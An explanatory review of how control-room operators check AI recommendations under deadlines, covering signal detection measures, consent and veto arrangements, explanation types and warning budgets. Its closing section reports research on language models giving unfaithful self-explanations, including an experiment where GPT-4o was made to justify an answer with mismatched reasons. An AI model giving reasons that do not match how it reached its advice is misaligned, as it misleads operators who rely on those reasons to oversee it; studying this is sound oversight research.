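# How operators judge AI control recommendations under time pressure: explanations, predicted consequences and outcome feedback

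## What an operator decides when a machine proposes an action

Power grids, railways, air traffic, ships and process plants each have operators, the people responsible for the system while it runs. Control-room software has traditionally shown data and raised alarms, but increasingly it also proposes specific actions, such as a new heading for an aircraft or a switching operation on a grid. These proposals, called recommendations, take effect only if the operator accepts them. They are usually right but sometimes wrong, and the operator may have minutes or less to decide whether to accept one. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have long studied how operators make this judgement and what information helps them.

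Suppose an air traffic controller is watching two airliners converge at the same altitude. An alert warns that in four minutes they will pass closer than the rules allow, and the software recommends turning one aircraft 20 degrees to the right. Software that warns of such conflicts already exists, as Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Researchers such as Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, are developing algorithms that plan new paths for controllers to consider.

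The controller now has to check whether the conflict is real, and whether the turn resolves it without sending the aircraft towards a third one or into a storm missing from the software's data. Accepting means reading the instruction to the pilot, who repeats it and turns. Modifying might mean changing the turn to 30 degrees, or giving the same turn to the other aircraft. Rejecting means finding another solution, such as a change of altitude, or judging the alert false and leaving both aircraft alone.

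The operator has to do all of this before a cut-off that comes earlier than the conflict itself. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call this cut-off in power grids the "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. After an overload alarm, for example, the operator has to act before the heated line expands so far that it disconnects automatically. If the radio call, the pilot's response and the turn together need 90 seconds, the controller has 150 of the original 240 seconds to choose the turn. An altitude change that needs longer has an earlier cut-off, so the controller may have fewer ways to modify a recommendation while there is still time to accept it. Designers of advice have to allow for these delays. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating aircraft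 trajectories, reports how long before the predicted conflict each advisory appears and what share appear at least 35 seconds ahead, because the surrounding aircraft need time to interpret, accept and execute the manoeuvre.

### Why control differs from one-off prediction

Much of the research on machine advice concerns judgements that do not involve a changing system. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, faked videos, online reviews, news headlines and the likelihood of rearrest. A photograph of a skin lesion does not change while someone judges it, and the judgement does not affect the next photograph.

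The two aircraft keep flying while the controller thinks. A turn that was wide enough when the alert appeared may be too shallow a minute later, so the risk grows the longer the controller spends checking. While a doctor who is unsure can often order another test, a controller who does nothing has in effect chosen to keep both aircraft on their current course.

Actions also interact. On a dense railway, as Mussi and colleagues point out, changing one train's path can affect the whole traffic flow, both immediately and later, and a switching decision in one region of a grid can have cascading effects in others. A recommendation that is sound by itself can therefore be wrong when combined with what a neighbouring operator has just done.

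"Correct" is also harder to define, because several different turns might separate the aircraft safely but differ in delay, fuel use and demands on the controller's attention. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by building tasks with one best answer. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission after a decision aid had recommended one. They had 25 seconds, and a missed deadline counted as an error. The task therefore includes a deadline and a penalty for doing nothing, but the mission does not change while the student thinks, and a bad choice does not make the next mission harder. Results from such tasks are good evidence about how people check advice, but weaker evidence about how they manage a developing situation.

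### Acting on consent and acting unless vetoed

In the example, the machine does nothing until the controller approves, an arrangement Mussi and colleagues call "management by consent". Under the alternative, management by veto, the machine announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless the operator stops it. The operator has final authority in both arrangements, but they differ in what happens when the operator is busy, distracted or undecided. If the operator doesn't respond under consent, the system stays on its present course, and the typical failure is a good action that comes too late. Under veto, the machine's action goes ahead, so the typical failure is a bad action that nobody checked.

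*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, an influential U.S. Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), treats accepting a suggestion and not overriding it as the same decision. This is a reasonable way to record decisions, but under veto it does not distinguish an operator who checked the action and agreed from one who never saw it. An explicit yes lets researchers infer that the operator responded, but not that the operator checked the action.

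A machine can offer an operator several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) report that GridOptions, a tool in a grid operator's control room, presents evidence for and against several options.

### Three kinds of support, and when each arrives

An explanation is information about how or why the machine made its recommendation. The controller might see a note that the software recommended a right turn because a left turn would enter military airspace, along with the wind data it used. The explanation arrives with the recommendation and helps most when the machine has left something out or miscalculated. For example, a controller who knows that the wind has shifted can see that the wind data is out of date.

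A consequence display also appears before the decision, but it shows what the machine predicts will happen if the operator accepts. Here it could be a line tracing the new path, with the predicted closest distance between the aircraft. This reduces the amount of mental projection the controller has to do. The display is still a prediction, and if it and the recommendation are based on the same faulty wind data, they will agree but both be wrong.

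Outcome feedback is information the operator receives after a decision about what actually happened, such as how far away the aircraft passed or, in a laboratory, which choice was correct. It comes too late to change that decision, but the operator can use it to learn about the machine before the next one. Writers often use "feedback" for both predicted and observed results, which obscures the difference between them.

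Many experiments on the information available before the decision draw on the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues set out in their 2014 report. "Agent" here means the machine. "Transparency" means that the operator can see into its workings, although, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) explain in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, some engineers use the word for the opposite, technology so unobtrusive that the user sees straight through it. The SAT model has three levels:

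- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action and the constraints the machine took into account.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection.

The levels are based on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Each step in Endsley's account builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues drop that requirement. They suggest that an operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3) when time is short, not the reasoning. They offered this as an illustration and did not test it, but it is close to the central practical question about supporting operators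 under a deadline.

Explanations correspond roughly to level 2 and consequence displays to level 3. Outcome feedback fits less well, since the model mainly covers what the operator sees while deciding. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used SAT to design their displays. The levels are broad, so two displays at the same level can contain quite different information. Many experiments introduce levels 2 and 3 together, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to either one.

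### Measuring the decision

An operator can accept or reject a recommendation that is either correct or wrong, which gives four possible results. Researchers analyse these with signal detection theory, first developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise. Accepting correct advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Chen and colleagues described the operator's decision this way, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to human oversight of AI more widely. False alarms are cases of over-reliance (called misuse in older texts), and misses are cases of under-reliance (disuse).

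Chen's table has a row for a case the theory leaves out, in which the operator rightly overrides the machine's wrong advice but replaces it with another wrong action. This can happen in a control room, though not when the screen shows only two options, so a high rate of rejecting bad advice does not guarantee good actions.

Let H be the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap, and the operator accepts anything above a certain threshold. Two numbers then describe the behaviour:

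$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is how many standard deviations apart correct and wrong advice appear to the operator. It is zero for an operator who accepts both equally often. Bias, c, is the operator's general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. A negative c means a tendency to accept.

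Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations from a machine that is 80% reliable, so 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The designers then add an explanation to the display, and the acceptance rates change as follows.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| H, correct advice accepted | 0.90 (72 of 80) | 0.95 (76 of 80) |
| F, wrong advice accepted | 0.40 (8 of 20) | 0.55 (11 of 20) |
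| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Bias, c | −0.51 | −0.89 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 84 | 85 |

The explanation has raised accuracy only by making the operator more likely to accept recommendations. The operator is no better at telling good advice from bad, and three more wrong actions now reach the system. Reporting accuracy alone would make the explanation look like a success because it would leave out both of these results.

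Whether the explanation leaves the operator better or worse off depends on how reliable the machine is and how harmful each kind of error is. The same change in H and F leaves accuracy unchanged if the machine is right 75% of the time, but lowers it from 78% to 75% if the machine is right only 60% of the time. The explanation prevents four misses and adds three false alarms, so it does net harm if taking a wrong action is more than about a third worse than missing a good one. In air traffic control, the difference could easily be much larger.

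So a negative c can be appropriate. With d′ at 1.53, reliability at 80% and both errors equally harmful, total harm is lowest at a c of about −0.90, almost exactly where the explanation moved this operator. If accepting a wrong action is instead four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best c is zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, similarly defines over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

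In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found the pattern in the example in one experiment with an 80% reliable aid. A fuller display raised H from 0.88 to 0.92 and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, with no detectable change in d′. However, d′ did improve when they pooled six experiments on similar tasks.

Values of d′ and c from different studies are not always comparable, because researchers count different things. Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's. In those cases, people took 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice, giving a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. They look reluctant to take advice, whereas the students choosing vehicles look compliant. Some of that difference must come from the counting, which excludes every case where the person already agreed with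 the machine. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when participants accepted the correct plan and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate.

F is also harder to measure than H, because a reliable machine gives participants few wrong recommendations to judge. In a block of 50 missions at 80% reliability, about ten recommendations are wrong, so a single decision changes a participant's F by about ten percentage points. (If someone accepts all ten, z becomes infinite, so researchers adjust the rate to slightly below 1.) Averaging over many participants helps, but a finding of "no effect on the rejection of wrong advice" is usually less certain than the matching finding about correct advice.

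### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the operator's belief that the machine will help reach the goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is whether the operator follows the machine's advice. The two often go together, but a controller may accept a turn proposed by software they distrust because six other aircraft need attention, or refuse one from software they trust because a pilot has just reported a storm. Tatasciore and colleagues list the risk attached to the decision and the operator's own skill at the task among the factors that can change reliance independently of trust.

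Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire after a block of trials. In the vehicle experiments, participants rate six statements from 1 to 5, such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". This gives a single average for the whole block, so it cannot show whether people trusted the machine more when it was right than when it was wrong.

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and the machine's real reliability. It can be good overall and poor case by case. An operator who knows that the machine is right 80% of the time might accept 80% of its recommendations at random. The overall match would be perfect, but d′ would be zero and only 68% of the decisions would be right, fewer than if the operator had accepted everything. In the worked example, the operator accepts 80 recommendations in 100 without the explanation and 87 with it, so the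 explanation worsens the overall match even though it improves accuracy.

A higher trust rating alone therefore does not show success. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because trust should fall if a display reveals that a machine is unreliable. Ratings can also stay flat while behaviour changes. When Gegoff and colleagues gave participants a more detailed display, hits rose, but neither trust nor the rejection of wrong advice changed measurably.

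Studies need to report accuracy, trust and discrimination separately because each can change without the others. They also need to report raw acceptance rates alongside d′, because one operator with a d′ of about 1.5 can accept eight wrong actions per hundred recommendations while another with a similar d′ accepts eleven.

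## What a short deadline does to the checking of advice

The controller who has 150 seconds to choose a turn needs to read the advice, recall the situation, check the advice against it and decide. The controller has to recall the other aircraft, the weather and what the pilots have just reported before checking the turn, which leaves less time to find an error.

Reading and recalling take roughly as long under a tight deadline as under a loose one, so a shorter deadline mainly reduces the time left for testing the advice. If reading takes 10 seconds, recalling 20 and answering 5, a controller with 60 seconds has 25 left to test the turn. Shortening the deadline by a third, to 40 seconds, leaves only 5 seconds for testing, a reduction of four-fifths.

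People also check advice differently when they hurry. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) cites a review by Edland and Svenson, which found that people under time pressure use less of the available information or use it more shallowly, give more weight to the sources that matter most, and stick to one strategy. A hurried controller might check that the turn clears the conflicting airliner but never get to the third aircraft or the storm. Controllers probably drop the rarer comparisons first, then stop updating a mental picture that may be some minutes old, though this order is an inference from the review's findings. They can't avoid the decision itself, because saying nothing also has a result, whether the system needs their consent or acts unless they veto it.

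### When a check is worth its time

Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d(t) the chance that a check lasting t seconds finds the error, and L the loss the operator avoids by finding it. If C(t) is the cost of delaying the action by t seconds, checking pays when

$$p \times d(t) \times L > C(t)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. The advice is wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1), a wrong action costs 100 and the delay costs 4. A quick check that finds 30% of errors is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3, which is less than it costs. A longer check that finds 70% of them is worth 7, so it pays. (Both delays cost 4 here to keep the sum simple. If the longer one cost 8, neither check would pay.)

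When a deadline rules out the longer check, the operator has time only for a check that isn't worth making, or no time to check at all. Accepting the advice unchecked may then be sensible, and an instruction to be more vigilant would make matters worse. Raising d(t), so that a quick check finds more errors, would help. In extreme cases, designers remove the check altogether, as with the collision-avoidance commands that pilots must follow within seconds.

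In this model, a more reliable machine gives its operator less reason to check, and the errors it still makes are more likely to get through. With the same invented numbers, even the longer check is no longer worthwhile once the machine is right more than about 94% of the time. The operator doesn't know p or d(t) and has to act on an impression of both.

The formula leaves out the harm done when a hurried operator rejects sound advice. If the longer check leads the operator to reject 10% of correct recommendations, and each rejection loses 40, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.6. This reduces the check's value from 7 to 3.4, which is less than the loss from the delay.

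L also depends on when the operator finds the error. Under veto, an objection that comes after the machine has acted may save very little. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper on what people need in order to supervise AI, similarly warns that extreme time pressure could undermine a supervisor's "causal power", the ability to change what happens.

### Conflicts that airline pilots missed

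The closest test of this with professional operators is more than twenty years old. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions to change an aircraft's path. The flight computer would carry out a clearance if the pilot consented. Each descent contained a different conflict, either in the clearance or in the way the automation would implement it. The experimenters varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display design.

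Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were trained and familiar with the aircraft. They also met a conflict in every descent, far more often than on ordinary flights, which should have made them more suspicious than usual if it affected them at all.

The pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, had distinguished from goal conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is at fault because it breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or because it is impossible, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's present one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction may be sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out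 the task in an unexpected way.

A pilot can find a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with something already known, such as the current altitude. To find an implementation conflict, the pilot must first predict what the computer will do with the instruction and then look for any departure from that prediction. Olson and Sarter's performance data and the pilots' spoken comments suggested that pilots had difficulty predicting what the system would do, and that poor feedback from the system made departures harder to notice.

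This also explains why pilots were most likely to miss the conflict when the automation did more than they expected. If the computer leaves something out, the pilot may notice because the expected change fails to appear where he or she is looking, but an extra change appears somewhere the pilot has no reason to look. Olson gives an example from the 757. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits already stored for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will now land in the opposite direction. If the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots often don't check for the deletion, so they miss an assigned altitude.

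Olson reports that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. For errors like these, d(t) rises very slowly with t, because extra seconds do little to help a pilot who is reading the wrong page or can't pick out the relevant figure on the right one.

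In Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on the same factors, poor detection was associated with both high trust in air traffic control, as one would expect, and low trust in the automation. The second link is surprising, since a pilot who distrusts the computer ought to check it more. Perhaps pilots who distrusted it also understood it less well and had weaker expectations to check against. Consistent with this, pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the system, possibly because they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet learned enough on the job to replace it.

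Operators can be slow to notice an error even after it starts to take effect. In 1995 the crew of a 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach, which left them short of time. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, and the computer turned the aircraft towards a different beacon near Bogotá. They took almost a minute to realise that they were flying nearly the opposite way, and the aircraft hit a mountain. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a similar delay in a simulated air-separation plant, where two operators had to take control from a program set up to make wrong decisions. Their quickest takeover came 114 seconds after the error. Two people are too few to give a typical figure, but 114 seconds would use up most of the controller's 150 seconds.

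### Advice before or after one's own judgement

Designers can also choose when the advice appears. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared two arrangements. People recruited online solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%.

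In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a countdown that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red, but participants could keep working on the puzzle. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Over-reliance |
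|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no timer | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No advice, timer | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Advice first, timer | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The two ways of giving advice were about equally good without a timer. With a timer, people who saw the advice first became much faster and kept nearly all their accuracy, but they followed far more of the faulty advice. Accuracy hardly changed because only 40% of the recommendations were faulty, which limited the increase to about seven faulty recommendations followed per hundred puzzles, and because second-best medicines still earned half marks. In a control room, following those seven might matter more than saving 35 seconds on each decision.

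Swaroop and colleagues attribute the rise to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner, so if they start from the AI's answer, they end up closer to it.

When people answer before seeing the advice, time pressure may favour their own first answer over the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem before answering from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the advice. Shortening the study time had different effects in different tasks, but the effect of reconsideration time was clearer. Participants followed the machine more when they had longer to reconsider. With less time, they tended to keep their first answer, whether the advice was good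 or bad.

The two results are consistent if time pressure makes people more likely to keep whichever answer they already have. This may also explain why over-reliance rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.44, when Swaroop's participants answered first. The timer shortened both phases. Less time to study probably left people with a weaker answer of their own, which they would give up more easily, while the 20 seconds suggested for reconsidering favored keeping it. The effect depends on what the operator has in mind when time gets short, so time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on machines.

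A system might be able to delay its advice only where the delay improves decisions. Some of Swaroop's participants over-relied on the advice throughout the session. In an exploratory analysis of people working under the timer, this group scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The delay did not improve their scores on easy puzzles. This agrees with the checking model, but to target the delay, a system would need to identify in advance which decisions are hard and which operators over-rely on its advice.

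In a smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first did not rise detectably when the timers were on. Once participants had worked with a timer, they stayed fast in blocks without one. Operators who learn a task under severe deadlines might likewise keep checking advice only briefly when they have time to do more, although a habit formed during 20 minutes of a fictional alien-medicine task is weak evidence about people with years on the job.

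### AI support when the alarms pile up

Conditions in a failing process plant keep changing, and dozens of alarms can go off while the operator is still working on the first. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) put 47 graduate chemical engineering students in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone had alarm lists and written procedures on screen. One group also had a box where an AI system showed the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and recommended the next step, including the exact setting for a valve or cooler. If that setting fell outside a second model's plausible range, the box showed only the range.

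In the hardest of three scenarios, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed, and other alarms kept arriving while the participant tried to stop the reactor from overheating. Across the scenarios, the group with AI support reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, came closer to the settings an expert would have used and reported less workload. The consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were nearly the same in both groups.

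The students with AI support also scored lower on situation awareness, although the paper's abstract claims the system increased it. They looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. This did them no harm in the experiment because Abbas and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the AI's settings were close to ideal. With p near zero, checking wastes time and following quickly is the best policy. The experiment therefore shows how much good advice helps during an alarm flood, but not whether the students would have caught bad advice. Their lower awareness is a reason to doubt that they would have.

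Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, watched 92 people use the same simulator with four kinds of support, ranging from paper procedures to the AI system. Some participants had trouble reading the AI's advice, before they could even test it. Several did not notice the suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following it.

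Many participants with AI support preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure properly. That is understandable and would often be justified under the checking model, but it means they relied on the AI most when they were least able to check it. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, saw apparent conflicts between them and gave up on the AI. A second source of guidance can serve as a check if the operator has time to reconcile the two, but during an alarm flood it may only add to the operator's reading.

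In the hardest scenario, none of the participants managed to attend only to the reactor alarm during the flood of alarms, even though a supervisor had told them to.

### Buying time with earlier warnings

If an operator won't have time to check a recommendation before the deadline, the system can request the check earlier. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition built around this idea. Entrants submitted software agents that ran a simulated power grid unaided for a week at a time, while an opponent program disconnected lines. An agent with low confidence in its own actions could send the operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

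An agent that raised alarms constantly would never fail without warning, and would be useless. Marot and colleagues prevented this with an attention budget. Each alarm cost one unit, the budget could never exceed three, and it recovered at 1.5 units a day, so an agent needed 16 hours to earn back a single alarm. If the grid then failed, the agent scored points only for an alarm sent between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. Anything later left the operator no time to study the problem, and anything earlier was too vague to be useful. With t as the number of minutes between alarm and failure, the score was

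$$S = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{|35 - t|}{25}\right) \times F$$

where F was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. A correct warning 45 minutes ahead earned 60 points, and the same warning about the wrong area earned 40. An agent that avoided failure altogether got 100, and one that failed without a relevant alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

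This competition simulated the operator with a formula, so it could test whether an agent recognises its own approaching failure, but not what a person would do with 35 minutes' notice. A real operator's attention also doesn't recover at a steady rate, and alarms from elsewhere in the control room would use it up too.

Even so, selective warnings allow a longer check and direct it to the advice most likely to be wrong. Suppose the invented machine that is wrong 10% of the time flags 15 of every 100 recommendations, and six of those are wrong. For flagged advice p is 0.4, so even the quick check is worth 12 against a cost of 4. The other 85 contain four errors, so p is about 0.047 and the longer check is worth 3.3. An operator who follows these calculations will stop checking unflagged advice and miss those four errors. Such warnings save attention, but they make the operator dependent on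 the machine's ability to flag its own errors.

More recent work has tried to limit the content of warnings as well as their number. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compares a standard assistant with one that gave less detail about problems the person could resolve unaided and used the capacity this saved to report others. Both alerted people to problems in a time-critical task over a channel of fixed capacity. The second assistant alerted participants to 94% of the problems their briefings had not covered, against 38% for the standard assistant. It also alerted them to 83% of those that arose late, when the standard assistant had no capacity left to report any.

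People working with the selective assistant detected 7.3 percentage points more of the problems overall and responded sooner on average. The gain was largest among participants who knew little about the situation beforehand, who detected 86% of problems instead of 74.5%. The two assistants differed in which problems they mentioned, when, and in how much detail, so the gain can't be attributed to shorter wording alone. The experimenters also controlled what each participant knew through briefings. In a control room, the assistant would have to infer what the operator already knows, and if it wrongly inferred that the operator knew a detail, it would leave out information the operator needed.

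## Explanations of how the machine reached its advice

Earlier warnings give operators more time to check a recommendation, but operators also need information about how the machine reached it. Many designers therefore show the machine's reasoning, so that operators can judge it without repeating the whole analysis.

A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want a detailed account of a model's inner workings, while pilots and controllers need a shorter one that helps them understand and anticipate the system's behaviour as they work.

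### The main kinds of explanation

| Kind | Input | What the controller might see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | The data behind this recommendation, and how the output shifts when the data change | "Distance to other aircraft 50%, wind 30%, airspace 20%" |
| Rules or a decision tree | The model's own logic, or a simpler model fitted to its past choices | "Predicted distance below minimum, and airspace to the left closed: turn right" |
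| Reward breakdown | The expected reward of each action, kept separate by goal | Points for separation, delay and airspace under each option |
| Change that would alter the choice | The current situation, the chosen action and an alternative | "Left turn if the military area were inactive" |
| Written reasons | A description of the situation, given to a language model | A sentence or short paragraph |

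Software produces feature weights by varying the inputs and measuring how the output changes. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single recommendation. SHAP uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, consider both methods useful for tuning algorithms but unsuited to high-stakes decisions in real time. SHAP's computing time grows exponentially, and a small change in the inputs can greatly alter either method's explanation. A controller who saw the weight on wind jump from 10% to 40% between two radar updates would have reason to doubt the display, even if the recommended turn stayed the same.

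When the input is an image, the weights can form a heat map. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made theirs by blacking out a square of 20 by 20 pixels, moving it across the picture in steps of 10 pixels and recording how far the model's score for its chosen answer moved each time:

$$\Delta = |s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{occluded}}|$$

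The map highlights the areas that changed the score most. Because the formula drops the sign of the change, a viewer can't tell whether a highlighted area counted for or against the answer.

If a decision tree made the recommendation, the system can display the conditions the tree applied. If a neural network made it, engineers have to fit rules to the network's past choices, and those rules describe the network only approximately. A complete set of rules is far too long to read in 150 seconds. It is better suited to training, where operators acquire what EASA calls "latent explainability", knowledge of the system that they later use to interpret its actions.

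In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose the action with the highest expected future reward, so its reasons lie partly in the future. If the designers keep the reward for each goal separate, the value of an action a in a situation s is a sum over the goals g:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_g Q_g(s,a)$$

An explanation can show the points the machine assigns to the predicted results, so the operator can see which goal determined the choice. This overlaps with a consequence display, which also shows predicted results but not as points.

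*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find how a situation would have to differ for an agent to choose another action. A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will develop after an action. The user names the action they expected, which implies an outcome. A second network, trained on the agent's experience in reverse order, works back from that outcome to a situation in which the agent would have chosen that action. The user sees this situation as a picture and compares it with the real one.

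Language models can write reasons for almost any recommendation. Cohen and colleagues asked their model for its best answer and three or four lines of logic. Companies are also investigating such models for technical work. For example, the programme of EASA's 2025 AI conference lists a troubleshooting assistant from the airline group Lufthansa.

### One turn explained in two ways

Suppose the software in the controller's example compares three ways to resolve the conflict and recommends the one that loses the fewest points. The numbers here are invented.

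| | Right turn | Left turn | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | −10 | −8 | −4 |
| Delay and fuel | −6 | −3 | −16 |
| Military airspace | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Work for the controller | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| Total | −20 | −45 | −26 |

This reward breakdown shows that the left turn lost only because of the penalty for the military area. Without it, the left turn would total −15 and beat the right turn, so a controller who knows that the military released the area ten minutes ago has good reason to change the recommendation. The table also has no row for weather, so a controller who has just heard a pilot report a storm may realise that the software didn't take the storm into account.

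The alternative is a single sentence, "The software would have recommended a left turn if the military area had been inactive." The controller can read this much faster, and it identifies one fact the controller can look up. But the controller cannot tell from it that the software ignored the weather. Many other changes would also have altered the recommendation. For example, a third aircraft that worsened the right turn's score by more than six points would have made the climb the best option. The designers have to choose which change to show, and the controller may not be able to check the smallest one.

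Neither explanation would show that the wind data was out of date, because the −10 for separation looks the same whether the data is current or old. The controller needs to see where the data came from and when. EASA lists data sources among the things an explanation might contain, along with the system's goals, the factors it weighed, the context it considered and any trade-off between risk and cost.

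### Reasons an operator can check

An explanation such as "A left turn would enter a military area that is active until 15:00" gives the controller a fact to compare with the airspace schedule. "This turn resolves the conflict safely with little delay" sounds like a reason but only restates the recommendation.

To be useful, a claim that operators can check must also be likely to fail if the advice is wrong. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and a claim holds up for 95% of the correct ones. If it also holds up for 90% of the wrong ones, a successful check lowers the chance that the advice is wrong only from 10% to 9.5%. If it holds up for just 30% of the wrong ones, a successful check lowers the chance to 3.4%, and a failed check raises it to 61%. "The turn clears the conflicting airliner" is easy to confirm on the radar, but it is a weak claim because it would also be true if the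 turn sent the aircraft towards a third one.

An explanation that makes advice sound reasonable without helping the operator verify it should change only the operator's bias, c. An explanation that does help the operator verify the advice should raise discrimination, d′. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation.

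### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the recommendation. The reward breakdown above is faithful if the software adds up those points and picks the highest total. If engineers instead train a second network to estimate the points afterwards, its estimates can differ from what the software computed. Methods such as LIME have this weakness by design, because they approximate a complex model with a simple one that behaves similarly on inputs close to the one being explained.

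The gap can be wider with language models, whose explanations may describe a sensible route to the answer that has little to do with how the model got there. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have criticised such self-explanations as unreliable and unfaithful. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) showed how loosely a model's reasons can be tied to its answer. For an experiment, they had GPT-4o classify a building's style and then justify the classification with an explanation that didn't match it.

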